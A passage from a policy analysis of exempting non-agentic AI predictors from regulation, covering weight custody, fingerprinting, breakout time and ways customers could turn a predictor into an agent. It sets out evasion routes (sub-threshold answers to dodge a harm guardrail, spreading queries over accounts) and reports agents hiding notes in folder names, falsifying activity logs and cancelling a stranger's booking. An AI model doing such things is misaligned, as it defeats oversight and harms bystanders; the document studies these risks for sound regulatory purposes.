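This is about one part in 185,000 of the computing in the example run. Three passes would take three days, and a real attempt might take longer because the formula leaves out attention and a small cluster may not reach 40% utilisation. The total computing would still be well below the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require a report. Under their draft, the conversion would therefore be lawful unless the terms of the exemption forbade it, and it would also be hard to notice.

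Memory is the tighter constraint. Ordinary training of the example model needs nearly four times the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft allows an undeclared cluster. Scher and colleagues included that cap to prevent illicit distributed training, but it would also prevent ordinary fine-tuning of the example model on any lawful undeclared cluster. Sixty H100s would have enough memory, and their owner would have to declare them, but inspectors might have great difficulty finding an undeclared cluster of that size.

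The cap does not rule out LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The original weights take up 600 gigabytes. Training an adapter with 0.5% as many weights would take about 24 gigabytes more, plus working space. In Akgül and colleagues' experiments, adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the model matched the accuracy that RL had achieved in mathematics. An agent may have more to learn than a maths solver, so an adapter that small might not be enough.

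The cap matters more for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Yandex's model, for example, has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. If the example model had 1.5 trillion parameters in total, its weights alone would fill 3,000 gigabytes, more than twice the cap. A regulator could consider this when approving a design, although storing each weight in fewer bits would save much of that space.

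### Keeping control of every copy

Because the training is so cheap, preventing it depends mainly on controlling who has the weights. The example model's file would fit on one portable drive. A regulator could allow the file at only a few declared sites, require encryption whenever the model is not running, have one of its staff present whenever anyone opens the file, and keep a register of every copy.

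At each transfer, inspectors at both ends would hash the file and compare the results with the register. This would catch a substituted or altered file, but not an extra copy made in transit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists verifying where models are, despite attempts to hide them, as an open research problem. At a site that runs the model, inspectors would have to hash everything the chips load, because an adapter can change the model's behavior while leaving the registered file unchanged.

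Limits on outgoing data would slow theft over the network. At one megabit a second, the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested for groups of chips serving users, the 600-gigabyte file would take 56 days to leave the site, or less if the thief compressed it first. A thief could also carry the file out on a drive, so guards would have to check people and equipment at the door.

The first full copy is the most important one to protect. Because an RL step changes few of the 16-bit weights, someone who already has an older copy might need to steal very little to keep up with minor updates. Further pretraining would probably change more of the weights.

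The licence for an exempt model should require approval for any further training, however small, because FLOP thresholds are far too high to catch the conversion of a model into an agent. Honest developers who need to correct errors or add recent data could do so at a declared site, with a new training record and new tests of the retrained model. This rule would bind a company that wanted to keep its licence, but it would not prevent the retraining of a copy that had already left the site.

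A ban on publishing the weights follows from the same reasoning. Yandex released its model under a licence that lets anyone modify it, and recommends a data format for further agent training. If a developer released an exempt model this way, every later safeguard would be useless. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and concede that it is not feasible to stop people using those. The ban also has drawbacks. Shen and colleagues value open models because organisations can adapt them to private code, and outside researchers would have to study an exempt model on the developer's premises.

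When a licence ends, inspectors could watch the developer wipe each registered copy and then check the drives. This would show that those drives no longer held the model, but inspectors would have to rely on earlier custody records to judge whether other copies existed.

### Models that resist fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights so that a stolen model would be hard to retrain. Most of this work aims to keep models refusing harmful requests, and outside tests have been discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%.

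Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared developers' claims with independent results. Papers on defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers put the best result at several hundred. In the one-day example, a full pass takes about 156 steps of 64 transcripts each. A model that resisted for 500 more steps would delay someone with 16 chips by about three days.

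Defences against retraining may face a more basic limit. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that provably slows fine-tuning by people who are not trying to defeat it. But the paper also shows that, for a broad class of defences that slow training, an attacker who knows enough can restore the speed with overhead that grows only linearly.

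*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This may work for a narrow subject, but agency is a broad one. A predictor has to know how people and machines pursue goals in order to forecast what they will do. A developer could leave out agents' transcripts, as the Yandex results suggest it should, but not the general knowledge that makes an agent capable.

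Even a strong defence would protect mainly against thieves, because a government that supervised the original training could keep a checkpoint from before the developer added the defence.

### Recognising a converted copy

If police find an agent on an undeclared cluster, inspectors who have the file can check whether it was made from an exempt model by comparing its weights with the registered ones. Models trained from different random starting points have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original. If whoever converted the model used an adapter and kept it separate, the original weights would match exactly. Comparing hashes is not enough, because any further training of the weights changes the hash.

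After RL, many weights should still match the original model's. Fireworks AI, a company that sells computing for AI, found that fewer than 2% of the 16-bit weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. Even if each of 50 steps changed a different random 2%, about 36% of the weights would remain unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning often takes larger steps. In *Glasseek*, for example, its learning rate was 20 times higher than the one for RL. After such training, inspectors might find few exact matches and would have to measure how far the weights had moved. Someone who retrained the model and expected this comparison could also try to disguise the copy.

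If inspectors can only send questions to a suspect model, they need a behavioural fingerprint to tell whether it was derived from the exempt model. The developer trains the exempt model to give unusual, agreed answers to a few secret questions, and a suspect that gives the same answers is almost certainly a descendant. The fingerprint is a harmless kind of backdoor, so the regulator would have to approve it and include the questions in the declared dataset. Further training may erase the answers, so their absence would prove little. The fingerprint also would not reliably identify a new model that somebody had trained on the exempt model's output.

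Both methods also come too late to prevent a conversion. They would be more useful for tracing a leak. If the developer gave each site a slightly different version, with its own secret questions and register entry, the answers could reveal which site had lost its copy.

### Judging the exemption by breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to make the material for a weapon once it decided to break the rules. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. They propose gathering chips in declared facilities, partly because other countries could disable them more easily there. Their draft agreement also allows limits on yearly chip production. It restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country could join, build up its factories and then withdraw.

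An exempt model would be a similar stockpile. The table shows how much time it could save a country that left the treaty. The figures exclude preparation and the memory cap.

| Chips available | Train the example model, then complete the scaled-up R1 effort | Convert a finished exempt model with 10,000 transcripts | Complete the scaled-up R1 effort on a finished exempt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 500 years | 1 day | More than 8 years |
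| 1,000 | 8 years | Under an hour | 50 days |
| 20,000 | 149 days | Minutes | 60 hours |

With 20,000 chips, the exemption would cut the other countries' warning time from about five months to less than three days, which is less than the MIRI draft gives an accused party to answer an inquiry. The warning could be even shorter, since software alone may be enough to run a predictor as an agent.

On this view, a very large predictor that could be converted within days should face the same limits as an agent of that size. But breakout time measures only how soon a country could have an agent, not how dangerous that agent would be. Many capable open-weight models are already available for conversion, so an exempt model no more capable than those would add little risk. This objection works for small exempt models but is much weaker for the example run, which is meant to produce a more capable model.

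Breakout time also matters less under domestic law, because a company cannot opt out of it. A regulator can seize the company's computers and prosecute its managers, so custody rules and penalties may be enough.

Two states can lengthen breakout time most directly by making sure that neither can use the weights alone. They could keep the file encrypted at a site they guard together, with each holding part of the key. A government that seized the encrypted file would then have to repeat the 146-day run. This works only if no readable copy exists elsewhere. The chips also have to hold the decrypted weights while the model is answering questions, so a government that seized a running site might still obtain them. Enclosures that erase the memory when someone breaks in could prevent this, but nobody has demonstrated them on this scale. Until someone does, treaty drafters should assume that a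 state hosting an exempt model could convert it into an agent within days, and should exempt only predictors whose conversion the other parties could tolerate.

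## Keeping customers from running the predictor as an agent

A customer can build an agent around an exempt model without retraining it or holding its weights. The customer needs only permission to send it questions and a program that acts on the answers. Guards at the data centre would notice nothing, because the weights never leave the building, and every answer could be a genuine forecast.

### How a program acts on forecasts

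Suppose a customer wants to repair some faulty software and can ask the example model only for probabilities. The customer's program could work like this:

1. The customer writes down a goal, for example that the software passes all its tests by Friday.
2. The program lists several actions it could take next, which may come from a fixed menu or from a weaker language model.
3. For each action, the program asks the predictor how likely the goal is if that action comes next. Say the answers are 31%, 44% and 12%.
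4. The program carries out the action that scored 44%.
5. It adds the action and its result to its description of the situation and returns to step 2 until the tests pass.

The predictor only makes forecasts, but if a customer's program uses them to choose actions for their expected outcomes, the whole system is an agent. LawZero's guarantees do not cover such use, although Bengio and colleagues require every choice made outside their Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. Auditors can check this in the developer's own software, but the customer's program runs on the customer's computer, where usually nobody audits it.

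Engineers have already built agents that work in much this way. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) describes one that operates a phone. At each step, software lists the possible actions and prompts a language model to judge whether each would help complete the user's task. The software scores each action using the probability the model gives to "yes" or "no", then takes the action with the highest score. The engineers had fine-tuned the model to give these scores, so the result does not show that a predictor without this fine-tuning would do as well.

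A strong model can also improve a weaker agent just by choosing among the actions the agent proposes. In *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), an agent with 9 billion parameters proposed eight commands at each step of a computer task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked the command to run, the agent's success rate rose from 50% to 68%. When the agent picked from the same kind of list itself, the rate was 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol is not a pure predictor, but a predictor could do the job it did here.

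Forecasts do not always help this much. In robotics, *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested models that generate possible actions along with pictures of their consequences. Choosing actions by these imagined consequences recovered little of the improvement that perfect choices would have given. Both results suggest that the benefit depends on how well the chooser can tell a good action from a bad one. This gives a regulator little reassurance about an exempt run, because the purpose of the run is to make a model that is very good at forecasting consequences.

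### How much ordinary software adds

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured what six open-weight base models, which had no post-training, could do when software carried out the commands they wrote. Without changing any weights, the researchers formatted each task as a log for the model to continue, and began the log with three steps from another model's attempt. If the model repeated itself or gave up before editing anything, the software gave it one hint. Each attempt was limited to 30 steps.

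The table gives the average success rate per attempt. For the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, it shows the better of the results from two kinds of scaffolding.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 39% | 27% | 26% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 38% | 26% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33% | 20% | 21% |
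| GLM-4.5 | 20% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7% | 13% | 15% |

The ranking did not simply follow model size. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters but did worse on programming than a model with 9 billion. Training data probably mattered more. Qin and colleagues also tested checkpoints of their own model, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27% during the stage that introduced agent transcripts. That stage also let the model read longer texts, so the transcripts may not account for the whole increase. Still, the result fits Yandex's finding that a model trained without transcripts makes a weaker but still somewhat useful agent.

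Post-training made the same models more reliable. With standard scaffolding, the company's finished version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 34% for the base model, and the finished version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 74%, compared with 38%. The finished models were also much better at correcting their work after a failed test. Qin and colleagues caution that the base and finished versions were tested with different set-ups, so the gaps do not measure the effect of post-training exactly.

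The scaffolding can be very simple. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three finished open-weight models with mini-swe-agent, which its makers describe as a 100-line agent and which gives the model a single command-line tool. The models solved between 90% and 98% of 642 programming tasks. Two more elaborate scaffolds changed the results by at most 1.7 percentage points for the two stronger models and 7.5 for the weakest. Across the whole comparison, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success.

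Scaffolding used to make a bigger difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 54% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that weaker models are more sensitive to scaffolding.

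Base models may still need a well-chosen log format. In a smaller test by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% of problems when the log had their preferred format and only 4% when it had a rigid data format. But anyone can copy a published format, so a regulator cannot count on customers lacking the skill to build good scaffolding and has to restrict the questions and answers instead.

### What restrictions block and what they cost

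In LawZero's design, the Predictor returns only a number, accepts questions only up to a fixed length, and keeps no memory between questions. A regulator could require these and other restrictions as conditions of the exemption.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What a customer can still do | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | Plans, programs and commands written by the predictor | Score actions that another model proposes | No written hypotheses, proofs or explanations |
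| Fixed question forms | Questions about the customer's own next action | Steer a process that the forms happen to describe | Each new kind of question needs approval |
| No tool calls | Action by the predictor's own server | Connect the answers to tools elsewhere | The predictor cannot look up data or run a calculation |
| No memory | Plans that the server carries from one question to the next | Paste the history into each question | Small, apart from longer questions |
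| Rate and length limits | Fast loops and long histories | Work slowly, or share the questions among accounts | Large screening projects become impossible |
| Delayed answers | Tasks that need a quick reaction | Pursue slow projects | No use for urgent forecasts |
| Human release of answers | Questions that look suspicious to a reviewer | Ask questions that look innocent one at a time | Expensive and slow |

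Restricting answers to probabilities does the most to stop careless or lazy misuse, because the customer then needs another source of possible actions. An agent can still use the answers, though. Kang and colleagues found that their 9-billion-parameter chooser did slightly better when it returned only a preference between two commands than when it also wrote out its reasoning, though smaller and larger models did worse without the written reasoning.

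Rounding the probabilities would help only a little. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model score pairs of finished attempts at computer tasks, one successful and one not. The model gave the successful attempt the higher score 77.5% of the time with a fine scale and 73.1% with the coarsest. Rounding might do more harm to a scientist who needs to know whether a risk is 1% or 4% than to someone building an agent.

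Software outside the server can also easily replace the missing memory. *AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, during test sessions that were supposed to be separate. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, the agents began writing messages in folder names. A customer's program can keep notes much more easily, because nothing stops it from saving them in its own file.

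Strict limits on the number of questions would damage legitimate work. At 100 questions a day, a chemist would need 27 years to screen a million molecules. Human review is even harder to scale. If the provider received a million questions a day and each took five minutes to check, it would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers.

Fixed question forms offer the best compromise in a narrow field. A form that only lets customers ask whether a given molecule binds to a given protein helps a drug company but is nearly useless for planning a cyberattack. But if a regulator approved only such forms, a general predictor would become a collection of narrow ones, and the developer might struggle to justify a 10^26 FLOP training run.

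### A task of 200 steps

Suppose a customer tries to run a 200-step task through a restricted interface. The provider returns only probabilities, delays each answer by one hour, and allows each account 100 questions a day. At each step, the customer's program considers eight possible actions. It can ask one question about each action or compare every pair, which takes 28 questions. The program can send all the questions for a step together, and carrying out an action takes almost no time.

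Alternatively, a second model does the planning. It handles 180 routine steps alone and consults the predictor only at the 20 hardest.

| Set-up | Questions | Time with one account | Time with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score eight actions at every step | 1,600 | 16 days | 8 days |
| Compare eight actions in pairs at every step | 5,600 | 56 days | 8 days |
| Second model plans, predictor scores eight actions at 20 steps | 160 | Under 2 days | 20 hours |

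Customers can get around the daily limit with extra accounts, but not the delay, because each step needs the result of the one before. Ten accounts therefore still take eight days in both of the upper rows. The second model avoids most of the effect of both limits because it sends fewer questions. Its 160 questions, spread over ten accounts, come to 16 each, which a busy scientist might send in a morning.

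Those few questions could still decide whether the task succeeds. If the second model chooses well at each hard step 80% of the time, and one bad choice ruins the task, it gets through all 20 about 1% of the time. If the predictor's forecasts raise the 80% to 98%, the task succeeds 67% of the time. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the actual difference would probably be smaller. The improvement Kang and colleagues measured was on tasks of at most 64 steps.

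The provider could also run LawZero's guardrail on each answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. The software therefore returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 30%, the log-odds would rise by 3.7.

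A customer could greatly increase the risk of harm through many answers that each stay below the guardrail's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and each of 200 answers adds 0.02. If the increases simply add up, the total is 4 units, which multiplies the odds of harm by 55 and turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 180. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable answers could combine like this and suggest dividing an overall risk budget among them. The provider could keep such a budget for each customer, but it would first have to know which accounts belong to the same customer.

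### Knowing who is asking

Most other monitoring therefore depends on identity checks. The provider could accept only registered organisations, verify who owns them, and require each to name the people and programs that will send questions. It could then apply one daily limit and one risk budget to the whole organisation, including its subsidiaries. Someone could still set up a fake company or borrow a university's account, so the provider would also need to look for separate accounts that act together.

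Some signs that a customer is running the predictor in a loop are easy to search for. Questions arrive at all hours, each within seconds of the previous answer, and differ by only one clause. Each question repeats a growing history of actions and results, and the same history may appear in questions from several accounts.

Honest scientists also produce most of these signs. A laboratory that screens molecules automatically sends thousands of nearly identical questions. A stronger sign is that each question depends on the result of an action the previous answer recommended, but automated research works this way too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies how a model's forecasts can help choose which experiments to run on a fixed budget. If software chooses the experiments, runs them and then queries the predictor again, the laboratory has built an agent. This may be one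 of the most valuable uses of a predictor, so a regulator has to decide whether to license it as well as check whether the provider can detect it.

There appear to be no published detection rates or false-alarm rates for finding agents among a predictor's customers. Suppose 10 of 5,000 accounts are running agents, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag about 108 accounts, eight of them running agents, and the provider could telephone them all. With five million accounts and the same proportions, the provider would have to investigate about 108,000, so monitoring is much more practical if the regulator limits access to a few thousand vetted customers.

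The detector also has to read the questions, which could reveal an unannounced drug, a legal strategy or a patient's illness. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company serving a model may choose not to store what users send, out of respect for their privacy. It also discusses how monitoring can concentrate power, and calls for more study before anyone adopts its proposals. To reduce the intrusion, software could scan the questions and the provider could keep them encrypted, allowing staff to open an account's log only after an alarm and with a recorded reason. Customers would still lose substantial privacy, because the provider would have to keep weeks of questions to catch a slow 200-step task.

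The provider should keep these logs on its own machines, because a log that a customer's agent can write to would be weak evidence of what the agent did. *AI Safety* describes OpenAI agents that worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

### Labelling agents and certifying servers

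Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, labels that show a website or other service which AI agent it is dealing with. The label could also show that the agent was using an exempt predictor's forecasts. A bank that received a request from such an agent could ask for the customer's agent licence before moving any money.

Labelling would work well for companies that want to obey the law. A dishonest customer would leave the label off, and a service that refused all unlabelled software would need a reliable way to tell software from people. Services can protect themselves better by checking what each request is allowed to do. *AI Safety* describes an Australian whose personal agent was trying to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled another customer's place. A label would have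 shown the gym that an agent made the request, but a permission check would have blocked the cancellation.

The regulator can get stronger evidence about the provider's side. The server's hardware could attest to the weights, the software that receives questions, and settings such as the harm threshold, and the regulator could repeat the check at random times. The provider could not then secretly serve a retrained model or switch off the limits for a favoured customer, as long as the hardware keys were secure and inspectors had accounted for all the servers.

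The attestation would not cover the customer's computer. The provider could also answer only questions from an approved program that runs on attested hardware, shows each answer to a person and passes it to no other software. This would stop ordinary automation, but it would also exclude large scientific projects that depend on automation. A person could still type the answers into another computer. For a 200-step task with 160 questions, this would take one person a few hours.

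### A predictor that checks another company's agent

LawZero wants companies to use its Predictor as a guardrail inside agents, so it is hard to ban every connection between the Predictor and an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that withholding an answer is a safe default only when doing nothing is safe. An agent controlling a chemical plant may need another fallback when the guardrail rejects its plan.

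A company that builds the predictor into a system that pursues a goal has built an agent, even though the predictor's weights do not change and it gains no preference about the outcome. *AI Safety* says that the "assurance boundary is relative", meaning that auditors can assess a model alone or a larger system that contains it. A law could likewise exempt the predictor and require the company to meet any rules that apply to the complete agent. Adding an exempt guardrail should not make a prohibited agent lawful.

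Drafters would also have to stop companies from using the guardrail as a planner. A company could submit eight actions and carry out the one with the best score, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. The risk is greatest if the predictor forecasts success as well as harm. The guardrail in *AI Safety* estimates both the likely benefits and the likely harms of an action, which would give the agent the forecast it needs for planning.

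An exempt guardrail should therefore answer only questions about a fixed list of harms, return "allow" or "withhold" instead of a probability, and limit how often an agent can revise a rejected action. These rules would remove some useful information. An engineer who learns only that the guardrail rejected a software update may not know how to make the update safer, so a person at the company could receive the details separately.

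Even if the guardrail only answers "allow" or "withhold", the agent's developer can train on those answers. An agent trained to get its actions approved might become safer, or it might learn which harmful actions the guardrail misses. The licence should forbid this training unless the regulator has approved it, and inspectors would need access to the agent developer's training record to enforce the ban. Bengio and colleagues have not yet made a safety case for agents built on their Predictor, so a company could not use their theorem as proof that its agent is safe.

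### After the answer leaves the interface

A provider can record that it returned "44%" to a question about a software repair, but it cannot see whether a person read the number, a program acted on it, or someone saved it for later. Chan and colleagues describe how each company sees only its own part of an agent's work. The company serving the model sees the questions and answers, while a booking website receives only the requests sent to it. Neither company can reconstruct everything the agent did unless someone combines their records, and the customer may spread the work over several countries. Osogami notes that stored results and shared work make it hard even to define where one use of a model ends.

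A customer could also use an exempt predictor's answers to train an agent on its own chips, and the agent could then run without the predictor. Kang and colleagues used 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol to train their small model to choose better. Their agent's success rate rose from 54.8% to 57.1%, and it no longer needed the larger model. Kwok and colleagues used a model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which nearly halved the practice a robot-control model needed. At 100 questions a day, one account would need more than three years to collect 117,000 answers, so rate limits are more useful against this kind of copying than against a single 200-step task.

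Because the regulator cannot watch the customer's computer, it has to rely on penalties. The customer who builds the agent should usually bear the main liability, even for unintended harm, because they chose the goal, wrote or bought the scaffolding, and could have stopped the agent. The man with the gym booking, for example, had not asked his agent to remove anyone. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not restore the other person's place.

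The provider should also be liable if it skipped identity checks, ignored alarms, or served software that the regulator had not approved. Otherwise it would profit from selling answers while small customers who could never pay for a disaster carried all the risk. If a separate company developed the model, that company should be liable for false statements about how it trained the model.

Liability for breaking specified duties, backed by compulsory insurance, seems better suited to a product whose main purpose is research than strict liability, which would make the provider pay for any harm even if it had not been careless. There is a case for strict liability, because the provider is usually the easiest party to find and insure, and the rule would encourage caution. But it would also encourage providers to monitor customers heavily and refuse any question that might conceivably lead to trouble.

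These measures don't restrain a government that both hosts and uses the model. It could run the agent loop inside the same building, exempt itself from liability and give other countries a log that shows only harmless questions. Under a treaty, the other parties would need their own equipment at the interface to record every question and answer. They would also need the right to stop the service if the host refused to explain what was recorded.
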